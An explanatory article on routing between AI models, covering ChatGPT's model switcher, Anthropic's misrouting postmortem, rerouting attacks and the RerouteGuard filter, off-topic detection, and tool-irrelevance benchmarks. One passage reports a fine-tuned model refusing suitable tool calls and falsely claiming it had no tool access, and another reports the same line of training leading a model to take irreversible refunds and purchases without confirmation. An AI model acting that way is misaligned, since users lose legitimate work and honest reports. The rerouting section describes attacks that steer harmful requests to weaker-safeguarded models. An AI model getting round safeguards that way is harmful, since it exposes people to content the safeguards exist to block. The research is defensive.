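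OpenAI restored the switcher and said it had fixed the faulty routing (Fortune, 2025). Altman also promised to show more clearly which model was answering. On 12 August, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and returned GPT-4o, a popular older model, to the menu for paying users. These changes let users override a bad choice by the switcher, whatever its cause.

The Decoder reported that some users instead suspected OpenAI of using the switcher to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. From outside, an outage and deliberate cost-cutting look alike, since fewer queries reach the expensive model in both cases.

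### Claude requests on the wrong servers

From 5 August 2025, Anthropic mistakenly sent some ordinary, shorter requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers it was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens, and those requests got worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) puts the initial share at 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine load-balancing change that unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

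This was a fault in delivery. The rule that short requests belong on the standard servers was correct, and users got the model they asked for. Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly.

During this period, about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The problem was much rarer on other companies' clouds, where the share of misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

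Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a server had answered a request, follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. Suppose a user sends 100 requests in five conversations of 20. If each request had a separate 0.8% chance of misdelivery, 55% of such users would have at least one bad request, and few would have more than two or three. If instead each conversation stayed on the server where it began, about 4% of users would be affected, but they would get at least 20 bad requests each. In both cases, an average of 0.8% of requests would be misdelivered. Sticky routing therefore produces a few users with a persistent problem and many who see nothing wrong, which fits the contradictory reports that Anthropic received.

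A small share of misdelivered requests is also hard to detect from test scores. Suppose Claude answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones. Misdelivering 0.8% of requests lowers the average score by 0.08 points, which is less than the 0.4-point standard error of a test with 10,000 questions. Misdelivering 16% lowers it by 1.6 points, which a test of that size would detect, but only if its questions passed through the same delivery system as users' requests.

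Anthropic gave several reasons why the problem was hard to diagnose. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Two unrelated bugs, which began on 25 and 26 August, caused other symptoms, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers, in some of the same models. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes are routine.

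Engineers deployed a fix to the routing rules on 4 September, and it reached Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September. Anthropic also developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and committed to running quality tests continuously on the live service. The live tests matter more for misdelivery, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server will pass no matter how many users' requests go to the wrong one.

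### Right for the user, wrong for the operator

In both incidents, the company agreed with its users that the route was wrong, but companies and users don't always agree. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Its main example was conversations showing signs of acute distress. OpenAI chose reasoning models because they had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its own tests.

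When testing began later that month, people using GPT-4o reacted strongly to the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that the system chose a model separately for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A mistaken switch therefore need not affect the rest of the conversation, whereas with Anthropic's sticky routing it could.

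Some objections to such a system concern its accuracy. If a novelist asks for help with a sad scene and the detector takes it for distress, a better detector would solve the problem. But a user in real distress may want GPT-4o and get a reasoning model instead. The user then thinks the wrong model answered, even though the detector worked. OpenAI and the user disagree about what a good reply is, so they also disagree about which models in the pool are competent to give one.

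The operator and the user can also disagree about cost. The operator sets $\lambda$, the weight on cost, and in the opening section's example, raising it from 0 to 0.3 moved a query from the large model to the small one. The operator might choose 0.3, while a free user, who doesn't pay for the extra computing, might prefer $\lambda = 0$. But the large model takes longer to answer, and some users would rather have the quicker answer.

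On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and low-cost Go plans to the reasoning model. They now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they picked "Thinking" from a menu. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* attributes the news to WIRED and puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

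OpenAI said the purpose of the change was "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argued that the company was saving money and expected many free users not to check which model they had. Gizmodo had no cost figures, but its reading is plausible. A router costs less than using the reasoning model for every message, but more than using the fast model for every message. Suppose a message costs 0.05 units on the fast model and 0.50 on the reasoning model. If the router sends one message in five to the reasoning model, the average message costs 0.14. Sending every message to the fast model reduces that to 0.05.

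If a free user asks a hard question and never opens the menu, the fast model answers. This resembles what happened during the August outage, except that OpenAI now intends it.

Paying users kept the switcher, and since March 2026 they have been able to turn it off. OpenAI also assigns models by subscription and usage. In April 2026, it moved people who reached their GPT-5.3 Instant limit to a smaller model that was not in the menu. Since October 2026, it has used GPT-6 Sol for most paid chats and GPT-6 Luna for free ones. These choices don't take a question's difficulty into account, so a hard question can go to a weaker model even if every part of the system works.

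### Routers that go out of date

A routing rule can become outdated when the models in the pool change. On 3 October 2025, within a week of Turley's statement, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better and judged that it now handled sensitive conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. The company then changed its rule to send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which replies faster, instead of the reasoning models. If it had kept the old rule, people in distress would have waited longer for a reply that was no better.

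The case for the new route depends on OpenAI's own measurements. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. Gizmodo linked the end of the earlier route to GPT-5.2 and the December change, but the release notes date the route's end to October.

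Between August 2025 and March 2026, ChatGPT's fast model went through versions 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, and its reasoning model went through 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. By 11 March, OpenAI had retired versions 5 and 5.1 from ChatGPT. A router trained on answers from the launch models would by then have been relying on data about models it could no longer route to.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time in the "Extended" setting, and it restored the old level on 4 February. For more than three weeks, a router using previously accurate records for that setting would have overestimated the model's reasoning time.

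Keeping the records current takes a lot of work. Moslem and Kelleher explain that developers usually train routers on data in which every model has answered every query. With 20,000 training queries, they must generate and grade another 20,000 answers for each new or updated model. Some routers, such as EmbedLLM, also need retraining whenever a model is added. ICL-Router avoids retraining by testing the new model on a small representative set of queries and giving the router a profile of the results. GraphRouter predicts a new model's performance from its characteristics and from patterns among the existing models. Both methods make it easier to add a model, but someone still has to check whether existing models have changed.

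Logs from the live service are a cheaper source of data, but they contain only the answer of the model that the old router chose. Used naively, they can make a better model look worse. Suppose the old router sent model A mostly easy questions and model B mostly hard ones:

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 85.0% |
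| Model B | 95 of 100 (95%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 63.5% |

Model B is better on both kinds of question, yet its overall score is more than 20 points lower. A new router trained on the overall scores would prefer A. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues that corrects for this bias. It combines an estimate of how well each model answers with an estimate of how the old router made its choices, and such methods can give the right result if either estimate is correct. But if the old router never sent B a hard question, the logs contain no evidence of how B would have done on one, and these methods can't supply it. Similarly, training provides no information to a router inside an MoE model about the experts it didn't run.

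### Inputs crafted to change the route

An attacker can gain three things by changing a route, according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*:

- **Higher cost:** simple queries go to an expensive model and waste the operator's money.
- **Lower quality:** difficult queries go to a weak model and users get worse answers.
- **Weaker safeguards:** a harmful request goes to a model that is less likely to refuse it.

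In the first two cases, the attacker typically intercepts and alters other people's queries, while in the third the attacker is the user. An attack that raises costs may be especially hard to notice, because the answers are as good as before or better, so users have no reason to complain.

RerouteGuard is a filter that checks each query before it reaches the router. Zhang and colleagues trained it on pairs of queries, some normal and some altered. A small language model turns both queries into vectors, and a classifier predicts whether the two belong to the same category. Training also moves vectors from the same category closer together and vectors from different categories further apart. The filter compares each new query with four queries known to be normal, and blocks it if at least three of the comparisons mark it as different.

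Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without the comparisons, which judged each query alone. It did well on open-ended questions like those in its training data but wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal queries from two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. The paired version made almost no such mistakes.

They then tested the filter with four routers, each choosing between a strong model and a weak one. Without a defence, 93% to 100% of altered simple queries reached the strong model, depending on the router, but none did with RerouteGuard. The alternatives were much less useful. Prompt Guard, Meta's filter for malicious prompts, reduced the attackers' success rate to about 4% or 5% but also flagged nearly all the normal queries. Llama Guard, another Meta filter, did little better than chance. A majority vote among the four routers stopped almost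 none of the attacks because the same altered queries misled most of the routers, so adding routers helps only if they make different mistakes.

RerouteGuard took 0.009 seconds per query, while the routers took 0.04 to 8 seconds, so it is fast enough to use.

These results cover a narrow set of attacks. The altered test queries were new to the filter, but they were made with the same three methods as its training examples. The test of blocked attacks included only attempts to raise costs, so it doesn't show how well the filter would protect the quality of answers or stop harmful requests from reaching a weaker model.

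Attackers who know about the filter can adapt to it. When they could see only the scores from the router and the filter, none of their attempts succeeded. When they had full access to the internal workings, 26% to 32% of their attempts succeeded, compared with 86% to 99% without the filter. An attacker is more likely to have such access if the operator uses a router and filter that anyone can download.

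False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. Zhang and colleagues give the average false-positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. Their main tests used equal numbers of normal and altered queries, but altered queries would probably be rare on a live service. If one query in 1,000 were altered, a filter that caught every altered query but had a 2.5% false-positive rate would block 100 altered queries and about 2,500 normal ones out of 100,000. About 96% of the blocked queries would then be legitimate. The rate would be higher for difficult questions, which most need the strong model, since the filter wrongly flagged about 4% of 11,421 genuinely complex queries. An operator could make false alarms less harmful by sending flagged queries to a fallback instead of refusing them.

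A filter alone is not enough to stop harmful requests. In these tests, the strong model, GPT-4o, complied with about 10% of 250 harmful prompts, and the weak one, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, complied with 76%. The combined systems complied with 40% to 45% even without a rerouting attack, because the routers sent about half of the prompts to the weak model. RerouteGuard can't prevent this, since nobody has altered those prompts to change the route. If every model in the pool had equally strong safeguards, a malicious user would gain little by changing the route.

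## Questions that fit no specialist

Suppose a university help system has three specialists, for algebra, anatomy and astronomy, and a student asks how to replace a lost bank card. None of them covers banking, but a router that picks the highest score will still choose one of the three, because one score is always the highest. To send the question elsewhere, the router needs a second rule that can reject even the highest-scoring specialist.

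When a question fits no specialist but the pool includes a general model that could answer it, sending the question to a specialist is a routing failure. If the pool has no such model, it has a coverage gap.

### How softmax hides a poor fit

Many routers use softmax to turn scores into percentages, which look like a measure of confidence. Here are the scores for two queries, one that suits the algebra specialist and one that suits nobody:

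| Specialist | Suitable query: score | Softmax | Unsuitable query: score | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 2 | 67% | −8 | 67% |
| Anatomy | 1 | 24% | −9 | 24% |
| Astronomy | 0 | 9% | −10 | 9% |

The second query scores ten points lower with every specialist, but the percentages are the same because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The ten-point drop multiplies every exponential by $e^{-10}$, and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the total. The same happens in an MoE layer. An operator who rejected queries whose highest percentage was below 60% would accept both.

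A sigmoid converts each score separately, so it would preserve the difference between a score of 2, which becomes 0.88, and a score of −8, which becomes 0.0003. But a cutoff on individual scores works only if the same score indicates the same fit for every query. With some text-matching models, longer queries get higher scores because they contain more words.

### The ADAPT rule

Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested a rule that compares the best specialist with a typical one. If specialist $i$ has score $s_i(q)$ on query $q$, the gap is

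$$g(q) = \max_i s_i(q) - \text{median}_i\, s_i(q)$$

The router sends a query to the top-scoring specialist if the gap between that specialist's score and the median exceeds a threshold, and otherwise to a general service. Suppose five specialists score 0.62, 0.31, 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 on an algebra question. The median is 0.28, so the gap is 0.34. On the bank card question they might score 0.24, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.17, a gap of only 0.04. With a threshold of 0.10, the router would send the algebra question to the top specialist and the bank card question to the general service.

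Like softmax, the gap does not depend on the overall level of the scores. Both queries in the table above have a gap of 1. The rule relies on off-topic queries scoring about equally badly with every specialist, so an off-topic query that resembles one specialist's subject can get past it.

To test the rule, Srun and colleagues used 14 school and university subjects from MMLU. Each "specialist" was a 40- to 60-word description that language models wrote from sample questions. The router succeeded if it matched a question to its subject. No specialist answered any questions, so the test measured topic matching, not competence. Sending a very hard algebra question to the algebra specialist would count as a success even if that specialist could not solve it.

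The smallest pool held abstract algebra, anatomy and astronomy, and each larger pool added subjects to the previous one. Each subject supplied 100 test questions. Half of the 300 off-topic queries were customer questions from the banking dataset BANKING77, and the other half were requests from CLINC-OOS, a dataset of queries to a digital assistant.

The threshold depends on the number of specialists $K$:

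$$T(K) = c_0 + c_1 \ln K$$

To find the two constants for a scoring model, the researchers took 100 other off-topic queries from CLINC-OOS and every possible pool of three to eight of the 14 subjects. For each pool, they found the value that 90% of the off-topic gaps stayed below. They averaged these values by pool size and fitted the curve to the six averages. An operator can find the constants the same way without labelled questions for the specialists. For comparison, the researchers also calibrated a fixed threshold on pools of three and kept it for every size.

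These are the results for Qwen3-Reranker-4B, one of the two most accurate text-matching models in the largest pool. Off-topic recall is the share of off-topic queries that the router sends to the general service:

| Specialists ($K$) | Accuracy, fixed threshold | Accuracy, $T(K)$ | Off-topic recall, fixed threshold | Off-topic recall, $T(K)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.8% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 96.7% |
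| 5 | 93.5% | 95.1% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 87.6% | 68.0% | 81.7% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 87.2% | 60.0% | 83.0% |
| 12 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 55.3% | 81.0% |
| 14 | 76.2% | 81.4% | 46.3% | 80.7% |

With the fixed threshold and 14 specialists, more than half of the banking and assistant queries reached an academic specialist. $T(K)$ prevented most of these errors, and the share of specialist questions sent to the right subject fell only from 82.6% to 81.5%. With 14 specialists, $T(K)$ also raised off-topic recall for two other models, from 32% to 72% for bge-large-en-v1.5 and from 66% to 94% for Reason-ModernColBERT. Their specialist recall fell by 5 and 4 points, respectively.

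Overall accuracy understates the fixed threshold's failure because off-topic queries make up half of the test with three specialists but only 18% with 14. If they made up half of the test at $K = 14$ too, Qwen3-Reranker-4B's accuracy would be 64% with the fixed threshold and 81% with $T(K)$.

When few queries are off-topic, the stricter threshold can reduce overall accuracy because it turns away some specialist questions. On these figures, $T(K)$ improves accuracy with 14 specialists only if off-topic queries exceed about 3% of traffic for Qwen3-Reranker-4B, or 11% to 12% for the other two models. Below those levels, an operator might still prefer $T(K)$ if they consider a confident answer from the wrong specialist worse than sending a question to the general service unnecessarily.

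### Why a fixed threshold fails as the pool grows

Part of any score is noise, such as chance overlap between the words of a query and those of a specialist's description. With more specialists, one is more likely to score unusually high by chance.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose no specialist fits, and each of the $K$ scores is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The median is 0 on average, so the expected gap equals the expected highest score:

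| Specialists ($K$) | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected highest score | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.63 | 1.70 |

The average gap is well below a threshold of 1.2 with three specialists and well above it with 14. The gap grows because noise alone makes one specialist stand out more in a larger pool, even though no specialist fits any better.

This model illustrates the effect, but the curve that Srun and colleagues fitted does not follow from it. Real scores are not normally distributed, and they are not independent, because descriptions of related subjects tend to score alike. The researchers chose a logarithmic curve because it is simple and lies close to the measured thresholds for three to eight specialists in all 14 text-matching models. They did not try other curves, such as one based on $\sqrt{K}$.

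The number of specialists is also only part of the problem. When marketing and sociology joined the pool of ten, off-topic recall for bge-large-en-v1.5 fell from 89% to 73%, even with $T(K)$. One of the new descriptions may have resembled some of the off-topic queries, perhaps because marketing and banking share vocabulary. This is likelier than noise, which would cause a more gradual decline. Reason-ModernColBERT's recall barely changed, so the effect also depends on the scoring model.

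A formula based on $K$ can't predict which subject an operator will add next. The test was also easier than real use because the pools used to fit the curve, though limited to eight specialists each, drew on all 14 subjects. An operator who starts with three specialists doesn't yet have descriptions of the other eleven.

The constants carried over fairly well to a second field, medicine. Srun and colleagues tested them without refitting on pools of three to nine medical specialties, using questions on subjects such as US history and marketing as the off-topic queries. With nine specialties, the text-matching models sent 74% to 99% of the off-topic queries to the general service. But they sent at most 66% of the medical questions to the right specialty, probably because medical specialties overlap.

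In larger pools, the gaps for specialist and off-topic queries also become more similar. Once they overlap, no threshold can fully separate the two kinds of query. Srun and colleagues suggest first choosing a group of related specialists and then choosing within it, so that each decision involves fewer candidates, but they have not tested this.

### Language models as routers

A language model can reject every specialist without a threshold. Srun and colleagues gave six models the query and all the descriptions, and told them to answer "service -1" if nothing fitted. The table compares some of them with text-matching models that used $T(K)$:

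| Router | Type | Accuracy, $K = 3$ | Accuracy, $K = 8$ | Accuracy, $K = 14$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | Text matching | 97.5% | 87.6% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Text matching | 87.5% | 90.1% | 82.5% |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | Text matching | 91.7% | 82.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | Language model | 96.3% | 92.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Language model | 96.7% | 84.3% | 77.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | Language model | 71.2% | 86.6% | 79.5% |
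| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 77.7% | 73.9% | 66.2% |

In the largest pool, the best language model was about four points more accurate than the best text-matching model. But Qwen3-Reranker-8B was roughly 30 times faster than Qwen3 32B and used about a thirtieth of the energy.

Even when allowed to reject every specialist, the weaker language models often failed to send off-topic queries to the general service. With 14 specialists, Llama 3.1 8B sent only 26% of them there, and Qwen2.5 14B sent about 60%. Phi-4, by contrast, scored low in the smallest pool because it often added an explanation to its answer, which the test counted as wrong.

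All six are fairly old open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and each received a single prompt without examples. So the comparison doesn't show how well a current frontier model, which would probably cost more per query, would route.

Another option is to describe the general service as one more specialist and send it the questions for which it scores highest. Srun and colleagues rejected this because one description would have to cover banking, travel, small talk and everything else the specialists leave out. A threshold needs only the specialists' descriptions and some off-topic examples.

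### When no tool suits the request

The off-topic queries in these tests were mostly easy to recognise, since a question about a bank card has little in common with astronomy. Recognising a mismatch is often harder in tool use, because a tool can match the subject of a request but be unable to do what the user wants.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), describes a widely used test. In its "irrelevance" prompts, none of the available tools can serve the request, so the model should not call any. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to the fourth version, lists 240 of these prompts and another 884 in a "live" set. In one example, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only tool calculates body mass index from weight and height. A model that merely matches keywords could enter 5 metres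 as the person's height and make up a weight.

That example isn't a coverage gap, because a model can work out the answer (25 square metres) without a tool. If the user had asked for today's exchange rate and the system's only tool had been a calculator, the system would have had no way to find the answer.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You et al., April 2026) reported that leading models averaged 80.2% accuracy on BFCL's irrelevance test, and open-source models 62.5%. The leading models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced.

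Some newer models do well on the few prompts that Lee took from the same test. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly called no tool on all 14 Korean prompts in both runs, and Grok 4.3 did the same on the 14 English ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash was correct on 13 of 14 in each language. With only 14 prompts, a score of 13 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 66% to almost 100%. These are also among the best results among 14 models.

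#### Near misses

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, studied failures in which models call an unsuitable tool. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on several mixtures of tool-use examples. In a sample of its failures on the BFCL benchmark, the model called the tool closest in topic and filled in the missing information. When asked about compound interest, it called a mortgage calculator. When asked for a lion's dominant genetic trait, it entered "Lion" as the identifier of a genetic variant.

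The table shows how many prompts each version answered without calling a tool. This was correct for the first two groups and wrong for the third:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | No suitable tool (240 prompts) | No suitable tool, live set (884 prompts) | Suitable tool available (400 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 213 | 713 | 0 |
| Tool-use examples, including many refusals | 230 | 773 | 374 |
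| The same kind of data with the refusals filtered out | 180 | 656 | 0 |
| Filtered data plus cases where the needed tool is absent | 180 | 586 | 0 |
| Filtered data plus near misses | 215 | 685 | 0 |

The version trained on many refusals did best when no tool fitted, but it had mostly learned not to call tools. It failed to call a tool on 374 of the 400 requests that had a suitable one, and in 255 of those failures it claimed to have no access to the tool. The researchers' own tests, set in a simulated office, did not reveal this problem.

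Filtering out the refusals overcorrected. Every remaining example from the public data contained a tool call, so the model had few chances to learn when not to call a tool. Adding tasks in which the needed tool was absent didn't help on BFCL, where some plausible-looking tool is always present. The model improved only when the researchers added examples in which a tool matched the topic of a request but couldn't fulfill it.

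As a side effect, that training led the model to take more irreversible actions, such as refunds and purchases, without asking for confirmation. In a simulated online shop that was new to it, the model took 64 such actions, compared with 24 for the version trained on filtered data alone.

#### What counts as a correct refusal

BFCL's scoring counts any answer without a readable tool call as a correct refusal. Another small model, Phi-4-mini, scored 100% because the scoring program couldn't read its calls. When Kovalenko and Redchych used a more lenient program, the score fell to 87.5%.

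A language-model judge can read the whole answer, but someone still has to decide which answers it should accept. *UniACE* (2026) gives credit for either politely declining or answering from general knowledge. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), the user explicitly asks for a tool that isn't available, and a direct answer counts as a hallucination because the answer should have been based on the tool's result. Scores from the two tests are therefore not comparable.

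*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task with a nearly identical one in which the agent should not act, for instance because a necessary tool is missing. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero and one that acts at random can't exceed 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5% across all eight kinds of task, one of which is insufficient tools. Success at abstaining was largely independent of general task-solving ability, so a more capable model won't necessarily notice a missing tool more often.

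Large collections of tools make near misses more likely. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tool collections that change over time. In that benchmark, Codex with GPT-5.5 found 90% of the relevant tools, but 80% of the tools it retrieved were irrelevant, and it could call one of those by mistake.

### Looking for gaps before deployment

Developers can start with the questions that every expert fails. They run all the experts on a test set, remove questions with faulty grading or no possible answer, and group the remaining failures by similarity, for example by clustering their embeddings. Someone then reads each group to work out what its questions have in common.

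The number of failures in a group of questions can mislead developers about which specialist is missing. Suppose every expert fails on 60 of 3,000 programming questions and on 40 of 50 questions about inheritance tax. Programming has more failures, but the 80% failure rate on tax is much stronger evidence of a missing specialist. To calculate failure rates, developers have to cluster the solved questions along with the failed ones.

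Small test sets rarely produce usable groups. The 20 coverage gaps in Lee's test average only about three per task type. Lee also asked each question in several languages, which offers another clue. If every model fails a question in every language, the pool may lack a skill, but if they fail only in Hindi, weak Hindi or a bad translation is a more likely cause.

Out-of-scope queries test whether the router can detect that no specialist fits. Developers can start by sending banking questions to a router that has only academic specialists. A harder test is to remove one specialist and keep its questions. If developers remove astronomy from the pool of 14, the router should send all 100 astronomy questions to the general service, but it could mistakenly choose a related specialist, such as chemistry or geography.

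An older benchmark, ToolBeHonest, applies the same idea to tools. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, it makes tasks unsolvable by either removing a necessary tool or providing an inadequate one. Developers should test both cases, since training on missing tools did not help with inadequate ones. They should also include ordinary requests to detect excessive refusals, and repeat the tests whenever the pool changes.

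All of these tests cover topics that somebody thought to include. A random sample of real queries can reveal others, but a rare gap needs a large sample. If a gap affects a share $p$ of queries, the chance that a sample of $n$ misses it completely is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

A sample of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of missing a gap that affects one query in 1,000. A 95% chance of catching it at least once requires about 3,000 queries, which would contain only three examples on average, too few to form a recognisable group.

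Running the experts on such a sample is affordable. Lee paid $51.56 for one run of 4,116 answers, so at the same average price, 14 models could answer 3,000 queries for about $525. Grading would be harder, because real queries don't come with an answer key. If the pool lacks a tax specialist, the developers may have nobody who can recognise a wrong tax answer, and a language model from the same pool may mark the same wrong answer as correct.

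Before launch, developers may have no real queries to sample. After launch, a gap can look smaller in the logs than it is, because people who get bad answers on a subject may stop asking about it. Developers can start with queries for which no specialist stood out, which should include questions like the one about the bank card. This approach is less likely to find the compound-interest question, because the mortgage calculator looks like a good match.

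## Why questions between domains get confident wrong answers

A boundary query draws on two or more experts' domains. In an invented example, a pharmacist asks how many 40 mg tablets to give a 60 kg patient who has run out of a controlled medicine and has no prescription. The dose is 2 mg per kilogram a day, or three tablets, and the law allows an emergency supply of at most five days. Finding the right answer, 15 tablets, requires both the medical fact and the legal one.

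A system with one medical model and one legal model can get this wrong without any sign of doubt. Part of the reason is that "confidence" can mean three different things. The router's confidence is the weight it gives to the expert it picks. The expert's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. Neither is the same as the chance that the final answer is right, which nobody can observe while the system is running. Some invented cases show how they come apart:

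| Question | Router's confidence | Expert's confidence | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine dosing question | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Very hard medical question | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Medical question, cautious expert | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Easy question that both experts can answer | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The pharmacist's question | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The router can classify a question as medical with high confidence even when the medical expert can't answer it. It can also have low confidence in its choice between two experts when either would do. An expert may have too much confidence in a wrong answer or too little in a right one.

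### From a near tie to a definite answer

Suppose the router gives the pharmacist's question a weight of 0.51 for medicine and 0.49 for law. With softmax, the underlying scores differ by only $\ln(0.51/0.49) \approx 0.04$, so a slight rewording could reverse their order. Under hard selection, only the top expert runs, so the legal model contributes nothing to the answer.

The medical model receives the question but not the router's weights. It correctly calculates three tablets a day, assumes a two-week supply, and answers "42 tablets" with 90% confidence. The arithmetic is sound and the explanation reads well, but the answer leaves out a legal rule that the model never learned. The pharmacist sees neither this omission nor the near tie in the router's weights.

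Showing the pharmacist the router's score of 0.51 would help only a little, because the router could produce the same near tie whether both models, only one, or neither could answer correctly.

The problem is less severe inside an MoE model, where the two top-scoring experts would usually both run if they were nearly tied. Words about the dose and words about the law can also go to different experts, and the attention steps can then combine the results. A near tie still matters when it falls between the last expert chosen and the first one left out.

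### When blending helps

The alternative to selection is to run both experts and average their predictions, weighted by the router. If $\pi_k$ is the router's weight for expert $k$ and $p_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert gives to answer $y$, the blend is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\, p_k(y \mid x)$$

The table shows two versions of the pharmacist's question, each with three possible answers. In the first, each expert splits its probability between the answers consistent with its training. In the second, the legal model gives the right answer and the medical model gives a wrong one with high confidence.

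| Answer | Medical (1) | Legal (1) | Blend (1) | Medical (2) | Legal (2) | Blend (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tablets (3 a day, 5 days) | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** | 0.08 | **0.70** | 0.38 |
| 42 tablets (3 a day, 14 days) | **0.50** | 0.05 | 0.28 | **0.90** | 0.05 | **0.48** |
| 5 tablets (1 a day, 5 days) | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

In the first version, both experts assign their highest probability to a wrong answer, but the blend is right because 15 is the only answer to which both assign a high probability. Selecting either expert alone would have given a wrong answer.

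In the second version, blending averages the legal model's right answer with the medical model's wrong one, and the system gives the wrong answer because the medical model has higher confidence in its answer. Blending would still give the wrong answer if the router's weights were reversed, whereas hard selection would then choose the legal model and answer correctly. Blending does lower the system's confidence from 90% to 48%, which better reflects the uncertainty.

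Blending helps when the experts make different mistakes and each leaves some probability on the right answer. It hurts when one expert is confidently wrong and the router would have picked the other. A more cautious rule scores each answer by the lowest probability any expert gives it. This rule picks 15 tablets in both versions, but only by 0.08 to 0.05 in the second, and one expert's low estimate can rule out a correct answer.

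*Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024) tested cautious blending on language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models often learn shortcuts for these tasks, like counting the words that two sentences share, and the shortcuts fail on new data. The researchers trained a router to spread different inputs across experts so that they would learn different patterns, then combined the predictions pessimistically in case one of those patterns no longer held. This made the model more robust when shortcuts stopped working. The experts shared one text encoder and chose from a fixed set of labels, which made their predictions easy to average.

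Averaging is harder with complete language models. Their token probabilities can be averaged only if the models split text into the same tokens, and the two answers may diverge after the first few words. Averaging the numbers in the answers would be worse. If one answer is 15 tablets and the other is 42, the average is 28.5, which neither answer gives.

### Why a specialist sounds sure outside its field

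A language model's token probabilities describe which words are likely to come next. They partly reflect whether a statement is true, but also whether it is phrased in the usual way, and a medical model has seen many dosing answers. Suppose an answer has 13 tokens. The model gives 12 of them a probability of 0.98 and the number of tablets a probability of 0.50. The geometric mean, a common way to summarise a whole answer, is

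$$\left(0.98^{12} \times 0.50\right)^{1/13} \approx 0.93$$

The summary looks confident although the only token that matters was a coin toss.

Testing also encourages guessing. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs $t$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains from answering only when

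$$p - t(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{t}{1+t}$$

If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for declining to answer, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if a wrong answer loses one point, and when it is more than 75% sure if a wrong answer loses three. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes much of models' overconfidence to benchmarks with no penalty for wrong answers, because developers train models to do well on them.

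The choice of training examples may matter too. A medical model trained only on dosing questions with complete information has had no practice noticing that a fact is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) provides some evidence of this from general models, the Tülu 3 family, tracked through the stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Training improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question but worsened it on questions with missing context. The sharpest drop came when the models learned from example answers, and the researchers suspect that few of those examples had missing context.

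### Do models decline when they should?

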